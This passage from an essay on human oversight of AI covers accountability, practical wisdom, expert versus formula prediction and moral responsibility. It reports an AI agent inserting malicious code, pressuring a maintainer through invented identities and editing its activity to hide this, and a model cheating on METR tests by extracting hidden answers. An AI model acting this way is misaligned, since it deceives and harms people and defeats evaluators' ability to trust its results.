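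Few overseers are this selfish, and a radiologist who cares about her patients will intervene well below 88%. The gap between the threshold that is best for her and the one that is best for her patients roughly measures how much courage the job requires. A hospital can narrow this gap by also requiring her to give reasons for a random sample of her decisions to accept the AI's output.

Throughput targets discourage overseers from intervening, much as a more laborious report would. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. If an engineer has to review 60 changes a day, and approving one takes five minutes while rejecting one takes thirty, then each rejection takes up extra time in which he could have approved five other changes.

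Blame may also fall unevenly because an overseer can use the machine as an excuse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest that managers who must answer to others may expect those people to value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. The same expectation would make "I followed the system" easier to defend than "I thought I saw something". Aghazadeh and colleagues also see a possible opposite effect, since people who must account for a decision look harder at an adviser's flaws.

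### Which kinds of accountability help

Accountability can make an overseer more careful or merely more defensive. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI-based hiring, distinguishes accountability from responsibility. Someone is responsible for a task if it is their duty to do it, and accountable if they have to explain and justify their decisions.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test in 2000, using a simulated flight task of the kind described above. They counted the events students missed when the aid was silent and the wrong instructions they followed. Students who were held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. People had followed wrong instructions partly because they failed to take in contrary evidence, and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their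 own.

Experiments with professionals gave a less clear result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, found that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But *Automation Bias*, also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. The link with felt accountability came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable. Or perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter's instruction adds little.

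In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

Reminding people of their duty seems to achieve less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which stressing to users that the final decision was theirs did not help. The contrast with the students is only suggestive, because the tasks differed, but it makes sense. Preparing to justify a decision requires a person to look for reasons, whereas she can agree that she is responsible without changing how she decides.

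*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people know before they decide that they will be held accountable, and don't know what their audience thinks. People who know what the audience wants to hear can just say it. Lerner and Tetlock also favoured an audience that asks how people reached a decision over one that cares only about the result.

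Under a good arrangement, then, a radiologist would know at the start of a shift that a colleague will pick some of her cases, including ones where she accepted the AI's output, and ask what she looked at and why she decided as she did. The colleague would not say beforehand whether he thinks the department overrides too much or too little, and he would ask his questions before anyone knows how the patient did. Requiring a report only when she overrides the AI has almost none of these features, and it shows her which decision her employer finds suspicious.

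Wilkins points out that researchers don't know how long the effects of accountability last, because most experiments are short. The flight experiments also mainly counted errors people made by relying on the aid, so they can't show whether accountable people reject more of its correct advice.

### A maintainer under pressure

In July 2026 somebody had to refuse an AI agent that was pressing for approval under false names. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how this happened during a test of AI systems' hacking skills. AISI ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

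In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which outside contributions to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody challenged the contribution in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it.

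AISI credits human judgement and ordinary good practice with stopping the worst outcomes, in several cases only narrowly. The maintainer did both things that oversight requires, recognising that something was wrong and withholding approval while others seemed to want it.

Invented supporters are effective because agreement is normally evidence. If each independent approval tripled the odds that code was safe, three approvals would multiply the odds by 27. Three accounts controlled by one agent count as one approval at most, and as none if the agent wrote the code. A maintainer who can't tell who controls the accounts does better to examine the code than to count its supporters.

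The maintainer had an easier position than many overseers in one respect. They were a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, so ignoring the request would have kept the code out. An engineer whose agent runs with automatic approval has to step in to stop a bad command, and it runs if he hesitates.

Whether the refusal took courage is harder to judge. AISI's account doesn't explain why the maintainer refused or mention any harm they suffered for it. They may have felt real pressure or merely found the messages tiresome. A single refusal also isn't enough to tell courage from stubbornness, since a maintainer who turned away every stranger would have blocked this code too, along with the honest contributions that open-source projects depend on.

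## Practical judgement where rules do not settle the case

A hospital tells its radiologists to accept the AI tool's result unless the scan clearly contradicts it. The tool reports no bleed in a man who fell downstairs, but the radiologist sees a faint patch that may be blood or a blur caused by his moving. A second scan would probably settle it, but it would take half an hour and a sicker patient is waiting for the scanner. Even if she is attentive, humble and brave, she needs practical judgement to decide what to do, because the rule doesn't define a clear contradiction or cover who should be scanned first.

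### Aristotle on practical wisdom

Aristotle called this ability phronesis, or practical wisdom, and most later accounts start from Book VI of his *Nicomachean Ethics*. He distinguishes it from theoretical knowledge, which concerns things that can't be otherwise, such as the theorems of geometry. Nobody can prove which patient should have the scanner in the way a teacher can prove a theorem. Aristotle observes that young people can be excellent at geometry without being practically wise, because practical wisdom also requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years to acquire.

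Craft, such as building or medicine, does deal with things that could be otherwise, but it aims at a product, such as a house or a healthy patient, whereas practical wisdom aims at acting well. As a result, Aristotle notes, we think more of a craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose than of one who can't help it, but in matters of practical wisdom we think less of the person who errs on purpose. A radiologist who deliberately misreads a scan to test her students still has her skill, but if she deliberately let a patient come to harm, she would not be practically wise. Practical wisdom also differs from cleverness, the knack of finding means to any end. A clever engineer will find a way to release an agent's code by Friday even if nobody should release it.

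Practical wisdom has several parts, and an overseer can lack any of them. First, she has to see what matters in the situation. In Aristotle's example, someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less for people's health than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Similarly, an overseer can know that movement causes errors but fail to recognise it in the scan before her. Second, she has to deliberate, working out her options and where they lead. Aristotle counts deliberation as good only if it reaches the right answer by sound steps, so an overseer who rejects a wrong output for a bad reason was just lucky. Third, she has to weigh conflicting considerations, such as the risk to one patient and the delay to another. Finally, she has to decide. For Aristotle, practical wisdom includes determining what to do, whereas understanding is limited to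 judging, as with a colleague who comments shrewdly on everyone else's cases but can't settle his own.

An overseer with good habits can handle many cases without practical judgement. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, borrow the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's comparison of a wise adult and a nice teenager. The teenager wants to do the right thing and usually does, but can't yet tell what it is in an unusual case. A radiologist with good habits never delays urgent care and never signs a report she doubts, but she gets into difficulty when resolving a doubt would delay urgent care.

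### Rules for applying rules

The hospital could write a better rule, but Immanuel Kant gave a reason to think that this can't keep working forever. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he argued that it takes judgement to decide whether a case falls under a rule, and that applying a second rule to guide that decision would take judgement too. He remarked that a doctor can know many excellent rules and still go wrong by failing to tell which one fits the patient.

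Suppose the hospital tells radiologists to double-check the tool on "high-risk" scans. When they ask which scans those are, the hospital says "any taken soon after surgery", then defines "soon" as within 30 days. The rule is now easy to apply, but it covers a patient who had a wisdom tooth out last week and leaves out one who had brain surgery 31 days ago. Somebody still has to notice that the rule fits both cases badly.

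Kant's regress shows that at some point a person has to apply a rule without consulting another one. Rules are still useful, since the 30-day rule leaves far fewer cases open than the first version did. The regress also doesn't show that a human must apply the last rule, since a thermostat switches on the heating at 18 degrees without using another rule.

### Trained judgement and opaque systems

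Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, rest their case for human judgement on systems whose workings nobody can follow. A system is opaque if its users can't see how it gets from inputs to outputs. It may be opaque only in practice, because it has too many parts for anyone to examine before the next version replaces it, or in principle, because not even its developers could understand it. Engineers have tried to solve this by building systems that explain themselves. Wood and Rebera think that explanations help but that someone still has to judge what to do with them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

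1. Users can't fully predict the mistakes of an opaque system, so rules written in advance won't cover them all.
2. People can learn to see what matters in a situation, even when they can't say how they do it.
3. They can direct this ability at the system itself and learn to recognise when it is near its limits.
4. So people with good character, trained judgement and some technical knowledge can use an opaque system responsibly.

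Wood and Rebera compare such a person to an animal handler, who can tell from small cues what an animal is about to do without knowing how its brain works. Most of their examples are military. A targeting system, for example, may correctly identify an enemy soldier without detecting that he is bathing, which many people would consider a reason to hesitate before killing him. They argue that nobody could train a system on every circumstance that might matter to such a decision.

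Their advice is more cautious than readers might expect from the argument. By default, a commander should not deploy an opaque system. If she understands it poorly, she should first look for a more transparent one, pass the task to a subordinate or learn more. Her superiors should keep such systems away from officers who lack the honesty and self-knowledge to recognise their own limits.

Wood and Rebera's most unusual claim is that judgement is a finite resource. Fatigue and stress deplete it, rest restores it, and a veteran uses less of it on each decision than a novice. They imagine a commander who sees enemy forces gathering. She can handle the present threat herself but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens, and everyone around her is equally stretched. She may then hand some tasks, such as intercepting incoming missiles, to an opaque system to save her judgement for other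 decisions. They picture a meter that runs from 100 down to 0. Someone who has delegated a task should finish the day close to 0, and if she doesn't, she delegated unnecessarily.

This last rule seems mistaken, because nobody knows in the morning how hard the day will be. Suppose the demands on the commander vary around her forecast with a standard deviation of 10 points on the meter. If she plans to use all 100 points, she will run out on about half of all days. To run out on only one day in 40, she must plan to use about 80. The 20 points she usually has left are not wasted, because they are a reserve for harder days, like a pilot's spare fuel.

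The evidence for a literal store of judgement is also weak. Psychologists used to think self-control drew on a similar limited reserve, but when 23 laboratories repeated a standard experiment in 2016, they found almost no effect. Lost sleep and long watches do impair people, so the idea is still useful for planning. But the commander has to use her judgement to estimate how much of it she has left, and she may do this worst when tired. A fixed limit on her shift length would protect her better than her own estimate.

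### What nobody can write down

Wood and Rebera argue that people should oversee opaque systems partly because people have abilities that nobody can codify. If anyone could codify them, they add, engineers would probably have built them into the systems already. Their argument depends on the premise that nobody can automate an ability without codifying it.

"Codify" can mean two things here. If it means writing an ability down as rules, machine learning shows that the premise is false. No radiologist can state rules that pick out every bleed, yet the tool has learned from examples to find most of them. Wood and Rebera's own account of opacity supports this objection, since they explain that such systems form patterns from data without anyone specifying those patterns. If "codify" means reproducing an ability in a machine by any method, the premise is true by definition. But Wood and Rebera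 would then need to show that no machine can reproduce practical judgement, which doesn't follow from the fact that nobody can write it down as rules.

Groff and Symons give another argument for a limit on machines. They accept, for the sake of argument, that a machine could learn good habits from examples, but they doubt that it could choose well between conflicting principles. Suppose developers train a system on one set of examples showing respect for individual patients and another showing fairness between patients. When the two conflict, the system needs a way to choose. A third set of examples might teach it one, but that lesson might conflict with something else in turn. This is Kant's regress with examples in place of rules. Groff and Symons think wise people escape it because practical wisdom is a power that no regular pattern of responses can capture.

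But people, too, learn when to put fairness first largely from cases. A system trained on cases that involve both principles might learn to balance them without a separate stage that ranks them. We would then judge how well it balances them by its performance. Groff and Symons took their examples from early chatbots such as Sparrow. Its developers trained it to follow 19 rules, but it couldn't settle conflicts between them. Such examples are poor evidence about current systems and no evidence about what is possible in principle.

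A better reason to expect machines to lag in judgement is that developers can train them most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents tests, some of which call for judgement, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the gap appears to be closing.

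AI agents also still miss things that most people would see at once. In one task from ShellBench, a test built from everyday tasks, somebody had to collect a child from school. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents overlooked this in 79.5% of cases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that most benchmarks hide such weaknesses because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark.

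Wood and Rebera can give up the premise and keep most of their conclusion. An overseer needs to see things that the system in front of her misses, and to be right often enough when she thinks it has missed something. It doesn't matter whether a machine could ever have the same ability.

### Formulas against experts

Research on how often experts are right in such cases is discouraging. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would reoffend. An expert could weigh the information in his head, or a clerk could put it into a formula. Meehl found up to 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

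William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgement in 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in almost half of the studies, while experts were clearly better in only eight. Formulas kept their advantage even over more experienced experts. Experts also did relatively worse when the information included clinical interviews, where one might have expected practical judgement to help them most.

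This is partly because a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the past judgements of clinical psychologists. The formulas applied the psychologists' approach consistently and tended to predict better than the psychologists did. They also automated, on a small scale, a kind of judgement that the psychologists had never written down.

In AI oversight, the AI system is like the formula in these studies and the human overseer is like the clinician. The studies therefore support Himmelreich's view that people should sometimes commit to deferring.

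Meehl himself supplied the best-known reply. Suppose a formula that is right nine times in ten predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but we learn that he has just broken his leg. We should ignore the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula does not account for it. An overseer faces a similar case when she learns that a patient had an injection of contrast dye that the tool does not take into account.

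People see exceptions like the broken leg too often. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions and would have done better to follow it every time. Suppose the professor has a broken leg, or something equally decisive, on one Friday in 100, and the formula is right on nine in ten of the others. Someone who always follows the formula will be right on about 89 Fridays, and someone who overrides it only for the real exception will be right on about 90. But someone who thinks he sees ten exceptions, of which only one is real, will be right on about 83, because he loses about seven Fridays to the nine false exceptions and gains only one from the real one.

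An overseer can guard against mistaken overrides by asking whether she can name the fact that makes the case exceptional, whether the system lacked that fact, and whether it would change a colleague's mind. The dye passes all three tests, while a feeling that the scan looks odd passes none. With some current systems, she could also supply the missing fact and ask for a new answer before overriding the old one.

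The studies did not test practical judgement in cases without an agreed outcome to predict. Researchers could score predictions about parole because everyone accepted what counted as reoffending. No such score exists for whether a commander should spare a bathing soldier, or for which of two patients should wait. A formula can still make decisions in such cases consistent, but somebody has to choose its goal.

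### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses who use it well. They worked together for several years to find out where they disagreed, and in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what is happening or about to happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse may sense that a premature baby has an infection before she can say why, because sick babies do look different and she soon learns whether she was right. Someone who picks shares meets neither condition well. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, since people also feel sure when the conditions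 aren't met.

Overseers of AI often meet the first condition only in part. A radiologist can learn the haemorrhage tool's known weaknesses, such as scans blurred by movement, but an update may change them. Wood and Rebera point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old version. This weakens their comparison with an animal handler, who works with the same dog from year to year and sees it react to a mistake within seconds.

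Most overseers fall well short of the second condition. Suppose a tool misreads 2% of scans and a radiologist checks 50 a day, so she sees about one error a day. If she eventually learns the truth about one error in ten, she gets one clear lesson every two working weeks. If the maker updates the tool every six months, she has only about a dozen lessons to base her intuition on before some of what she has learned goes out of date.

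An engineer who supervises a coding agent is better placed in some respects. If the code crashes, he knows within minutes, so his sense that a change will break something may deserve trust. His sense that a change is secure deserves much less, because he may not hear about a security flaw for years, if ever. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven competence fractionated expertise, and the engineer may not notice when he moves from judgements he makes well to ones he doesn't. He should treat an untested intuition that he ought to stop as a reason to look harder, since that takes little effort, but he shouldn't give much weight to an untested intuition that all is well.

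### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the early-warning system reported one American missile launch, then four more. His job was to tell his superiors whether the country was under attack. He told them, correctly, that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

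Some illustrative figures show why he could reasonably doubt a good system. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, the system would detect 99% of attacks, and it would give a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of an attack, given an alarm, as

(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. In ten million such nights there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Nearly all alarms would be false because attacks are so much rarer than faults.

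The result of the calculation depends on the figures used, and Petrov had nowhere to look them up. Relations between the superpowers were the worst they had been in years, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that same month. If the chance of an attack that night was 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives about 50%. Thirty years later, Petrov told the BBC that he thought the odds had been fifty-fifty. Bayes' theorem shows how to combine the figures, but Petrov had to judge for himself whether to treat that night as an ordinary one or as a night in a crisis.

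Petrov had good reasons to doubt the alarm, and he could state them. He reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, something the system did not take into account. Suppose only one real attack in 50 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles would then favour a false alarm by 25 to 1 and lower the probability of a real attack from 50% to about 4%. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

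A 4% chance of nuclear attack is still frightening, so he had to weigh the two possible mistakes. If the attack was real and he called it a false alarm, Soviet leaders would have lost minutes of warning, though ground radar should have picked up the missiles before they landed. If the alarm was false and he confirmed it, leaders with only minutes to decide might have started a war. On these figures, he was right to call it a false alarm.

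Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false were better evidence than his gut feeling, although he spoke of the feeling and people often credit it. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, the feeling deserved little trust, because nobody has practised on real nuclear attacks. One correct call does not prove that he had practical wisdom, just as one refusal did not prove the open-source maintainer's courage. There is also a case for a strict rule that officers pass every warning upwards, because people with more information can then judge it. Petrov's superiors might also have recognised the alarm as false.

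### How METR counted cheating

METR faced a slower decision in June 2026, when it reported its tests of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes in half of its attempts. Task length here means the time a person would need, not the time the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

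GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it submitted work with code to reveal the hidden tests. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but this time it also published results that counted them differently.

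| How METR counts attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Newsroom America reports that METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, the choice of how to count changes the result by the equivalent of about 18 months of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

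METR had a rule for counting attempts in which a model cheated, but the rule didn't settle how to interpret the resulting number. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with software work it didn't do, although that result may interest someone who wants to know how well the model gets round safeguards. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data from several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The best way to count depends on what one wants to know, and a counting rule can't settle that.

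METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research.

This looks like good practical judgement. METR kept to the rule it had set in advance, which guards against choosing whichever count gives a welcome answer, and it published the alternatives so that readers could see how much the result depended on the rule. It then declined to rely on a precise number it had reason to distrust. The appeal to the trend is the weakest step, because an evaluator who used the trend to interpret an unclear measurement would be likely to miss a model that broke sharply with it. The benchmark scores are more independent evidence, but they came from the company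 whose model METR was judging.

METR's later work required more judgement and gave outsiders less chance to check it. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and they report that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Their best guess, which Rodriguez gives in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader who disagreed with METR could pick another row of the table, but here Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Rodriguez reports that METR acknowledges readers therefore have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

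## What makes an overseer responsible

People who can't check an overseer's judgement hope that she is at least responsible, but the word has several meanings. Suppose an AI tool misses a bleed, the radiologist on duty signs the report, and the patient dies. If the family asks whether she was responsible for the death, they want to know whether she is to blame. The hospital's rota made her responsible for that night's scans, meaning she had a duty to check them. Her colleagues may also call her a responsible person, as praise for her character.

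She had the duty even if nobody could have seen the bleed, in which case she isn't to blame. She could also do everything on her list of duties and still not be a responsible person. The philosopher Nicole Vincent points out that when we call someone responsible in this sense, we are praising more than a single good act. Vincent takes the idea from Garrath Williams, who in 2008 described responsibility as a moral virtue. Williams connects the virtue with institutions, which assign many of our particular duties but also need people who will deal with their failings. A hospital can require radiologists to check every scan the tool has marked. If the tool stops marking children's scans altogether, none of their listed duties covers this, and the hospital depends on someone to raise it anyway.

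### Answering for a belief

An overseer's mistake often starts with a false belief, such as that a scan is clear. Code, in *Epistemic Responsibility*, describes an obligation to "know well". Koggel (2016), in *The Epistemological and the Moral/Political in Epistemic Responsibility*, explains that for Code the credibility of a claim depends on the person making it as much as on the thing known. We should therefore ask how a radiologist read the scan before deciding whether to trust her "no bleed". Code also rejects the traditional picture of a person who acquires knowledge alone. A radiologist's belief that her tool is reliable rests on the maker's figures, her colleagues' audits and what patients tell her, so knowing well includes asking where this information came from.

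A radiologist can't decide to believe that a scan shows a bleed, because we can't choose what to believe. Montmarquet (2006), in *Virtue and voluntarism*, argues that we can still be held responsible for our beliefs because we control how carefully, open-mindedly and courageously we form them, and that this is usually what we praise or blame people for. He gives the example of filling in a tax return, where being careful is a way of doing the sums, whereas turning off the television is a separate act that may lead to fewer mistakes.

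He thinks that blaming people only for separate acts overlooks what caused those acts. In his main example, the chair of a church committee believes false gossip about a candidate, partly because she once turned him down. The chair should have investigated, but he thought he already had enough evidence because he cared too little about the truth.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reports Michael Zimmerman's objection that taking care is something we do, while a belief is a state that results from it, so our control over the belief is still indirect. An overseer's employer can ask her to take care whether or not he is right. A more practical difficulty is Montmarquet's claim that we can show such a virtue, at least to a reasonable degree, simply by trying. This is plausible for the next ten minutes, but over a three-hour watch attention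 tends to fade even in people who are trying.

Montmarquet also denies that we have a duty to be careful about everything. Haste is blameworthy when something depends on getting the answer right, so an engineer may skim a request to read a harmless file but not a request to delete one. This seems right, provided the engineer has looked closely enough to know which kind of request it is.

### When ignorance is no excuse

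Suppose the engineer approves a command that he thinks clears temporary files, and it deletes the customer records. He can truthfully say that he didn't know. Ignorance usually excuses people, but not if they are to blame for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument, due to Zimmerman and developed by Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy, that they very rarely are:

1. The engineer is to blame for what he did in ignorance only if he is to blame for the ignorance.
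2. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from something he was to blame for doing or omitting earlier, such as ignoring the agent's manual.
3. He is to blame for ignoring the manual only if he knew at the time that this was wrong, or if he was to blame for not knowing that either.
4. So he is to blame only if, at some point, he did something that he consciously believed he ought not to do.

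Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act that leaves a person ignorant later, such as ignoring a manual. Few people think they are doing wrong when they ignore a manual. If people are to blame for their ignorance only when they thought the benighting act was wrong, then most of the blame we give to careless people is mistaken.

Most philosophers reject the conclusion, though they disagree about which step fails. Alexander Guerrero thinks that if the engineer suspects the command might be destructive and approves it anyway, he can be to blame without being sure that he is doing wrong. William FitzPatrick holds that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to because of a vice such as laziness or overconfidence. Levy replies that a lazy person who doesn't see his laziness as a fault has no reason, from his own point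 of view, to correct it. That may explain why he doesn't change, but it doesn't seem to excuse someone whose job is to check.

Vice can't explain every case. George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute there takes hours, and she forgets the dog. She is neither lazy nor uncaring, yet many people would blame her. Philosophers called capacitarians explain this by saying that she could and should have remembered. Rudy defends a version of this view in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* and argues that the regress depends on too narrow an idea of control.

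The capacitarian test considers a person's abilities and the obstacles in their way. It suits overseers because an employer can investigate both. An engineer who could have read the command had the ability to know what it did, but faced a serious obstacle if the prompt hid this.

But the test is hard to apply to a single miss. Suppose a radiologist works with the same care all year and catches 93 of every 100 errors. Her record shows that she can generally spot errors of this kind, but not that she could have spotted any particular one she missed. If her manager blames her for every miss, he is blaming her for being less than perfect. He would do better to ask whether she looked at those scans as carefully as at the others.

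### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues connect moral responsibility directly with good oversight. They assume that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person needs in order to reduce it. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What the overseer needs | An example of someone who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
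| Causal power | The power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Someone whose stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | Sufficient knowledge of the situation, including how to reduce the risk | Someone who doesn't know what the system is doing |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on any available course of action and follow it through | Someone severely short of sleep |
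| Fitting intentions | The intention to reduce risk while giving other interests suitable weight | A racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings of people of colour |

In their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. This gives them the formula

Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions.

The racist overseer shows why the fourth condition, fitting intentions, has to be separate. He has power, knows what he is doing and controls himself, so he is fully responsible for his decisions, yet he makes the system more dangerous. An overseer's intentions can also fail to fit the role without any ill will. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who has to pick the best candidates for interview and also check an AI system for unfairness. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people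 whose applications look weaker, her two duties conflict, and she may neglect the fairness check.

The conditions come in degrees, and the job determines how much of each is enough. An overseer of a factory robot may need the power to stop it within milliseconds, while someone checking university applications may need only the power to disregard a recommendation and report the problem. Several people can meet the conditions for responsibility at once, so an overseer and her employer can both be responsible for the same risk.

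Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in the European Union's AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system. They find little in the Act about overseers' intentions, because the law mostly regulates what people do. A hospital could therefore meet every requirement on the Act's list and still appoint an overseer who doesn't care.

### An overseer who meets the conditions and judges badly

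Sterz and colleagues left competence out of the four conditions because they think the conditions already cover most of it. Being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it. They accept that an incompetent person is unlikely to be effective, because he will struggle to gain enough knowledge or to use his power well.

The diligent senior radiologist from the start of this report appears to meet all four conditions. He can amend any report, and he has the scans, the patients' histories and the list of the tool's known weaknesses. He is rested, attentive and anxious to protect patients. Yet his audit raised the number of wrong results from 20 to 57. If he does meet the four conditions, they aren't sufficient for effective oversight.

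Sterz and colleagues could answer that a man who mistakes a calcium deposit for blood lacks epistemic access. Their definition requires knowledge, and he doesn't know what is on the scan, however much information he has. This answer preserves the definition, but it makes good judgement part of epistemic access. The hospital then can't ensure he has access just by giving him the right information, and counting his mistakes may be the only way to find out whether he has it.

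The answer also creates a problem for the other half of the formula. Epistemic access is a condition of moral responsibility too, so an overseer who misjudges a scan would not be responsible for the result, even if she misjudged it because she hardly looked. Sterz and colleagues would have to trace her responsibility back to an earlier moment when she did know enough, such as when she chose to hurry. That works for the indifferent radiologist, who knows that she is skipping scans, but it works badly for someone who has become complacent without noticing. Tracing responsibility back this way also revives the regress about culpable ignorance.

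A simpler repair is to distinguish having enough information from judging it well. Moral responsibility would require enough information and the ability to use it with reasonable care. Effectiveness would also require good judgement, so the formula would need competence as a third term. The diligent radiologist would then be responsible for the reports he changed but not effective. That seems right, and it fits the mild blame he deserves, since he tried hard and the hospital kept him in a job he was bad at.

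### Responsibility gaps

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't fully predict what they will do, and their users can't control it, so when such a machine harms someone, there may be no one we can fairly blame. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) adds that blame is only part of the problem. A doctor who has lost control of the system she works with may also be unable to justify a decision to her patient or meet the standards of her profession.

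The size of the gap depends on how much a person must foresee to be responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the person must believe that this specific kind of outcome might occur, while others think foreseeing harm in more general terms is enough. Suppose a hospital scans 300 patients with bleeds a year, its tool misses 5% of the bleeds, and radiologists catch two-thirds of those misses. About five bleeds a year will go unnoticed. The manager who bought the tool can't know which patients will suffer, but he can know roughly how many will. He may have a good defence, for instance that more bleeds went unnoticed before the hospital had the tool, but he can't say that the harm was unforeseeable.

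The more general requirement seems right for someone who deploys a system on thousands of people. It closes much of the gap, but some remains when a system fails in a way nobody had reason to expect.

### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent such gaps in 2018. They built on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from one person's actions to a whole arrangement of AI, people and institutions. They call such an arrangement under "meaningful human control" if it meets two conditions:

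- **Tracking:** its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and changes when those reasons change.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved understands what the system can really do and is aware of being morally responsible for its behaviour.

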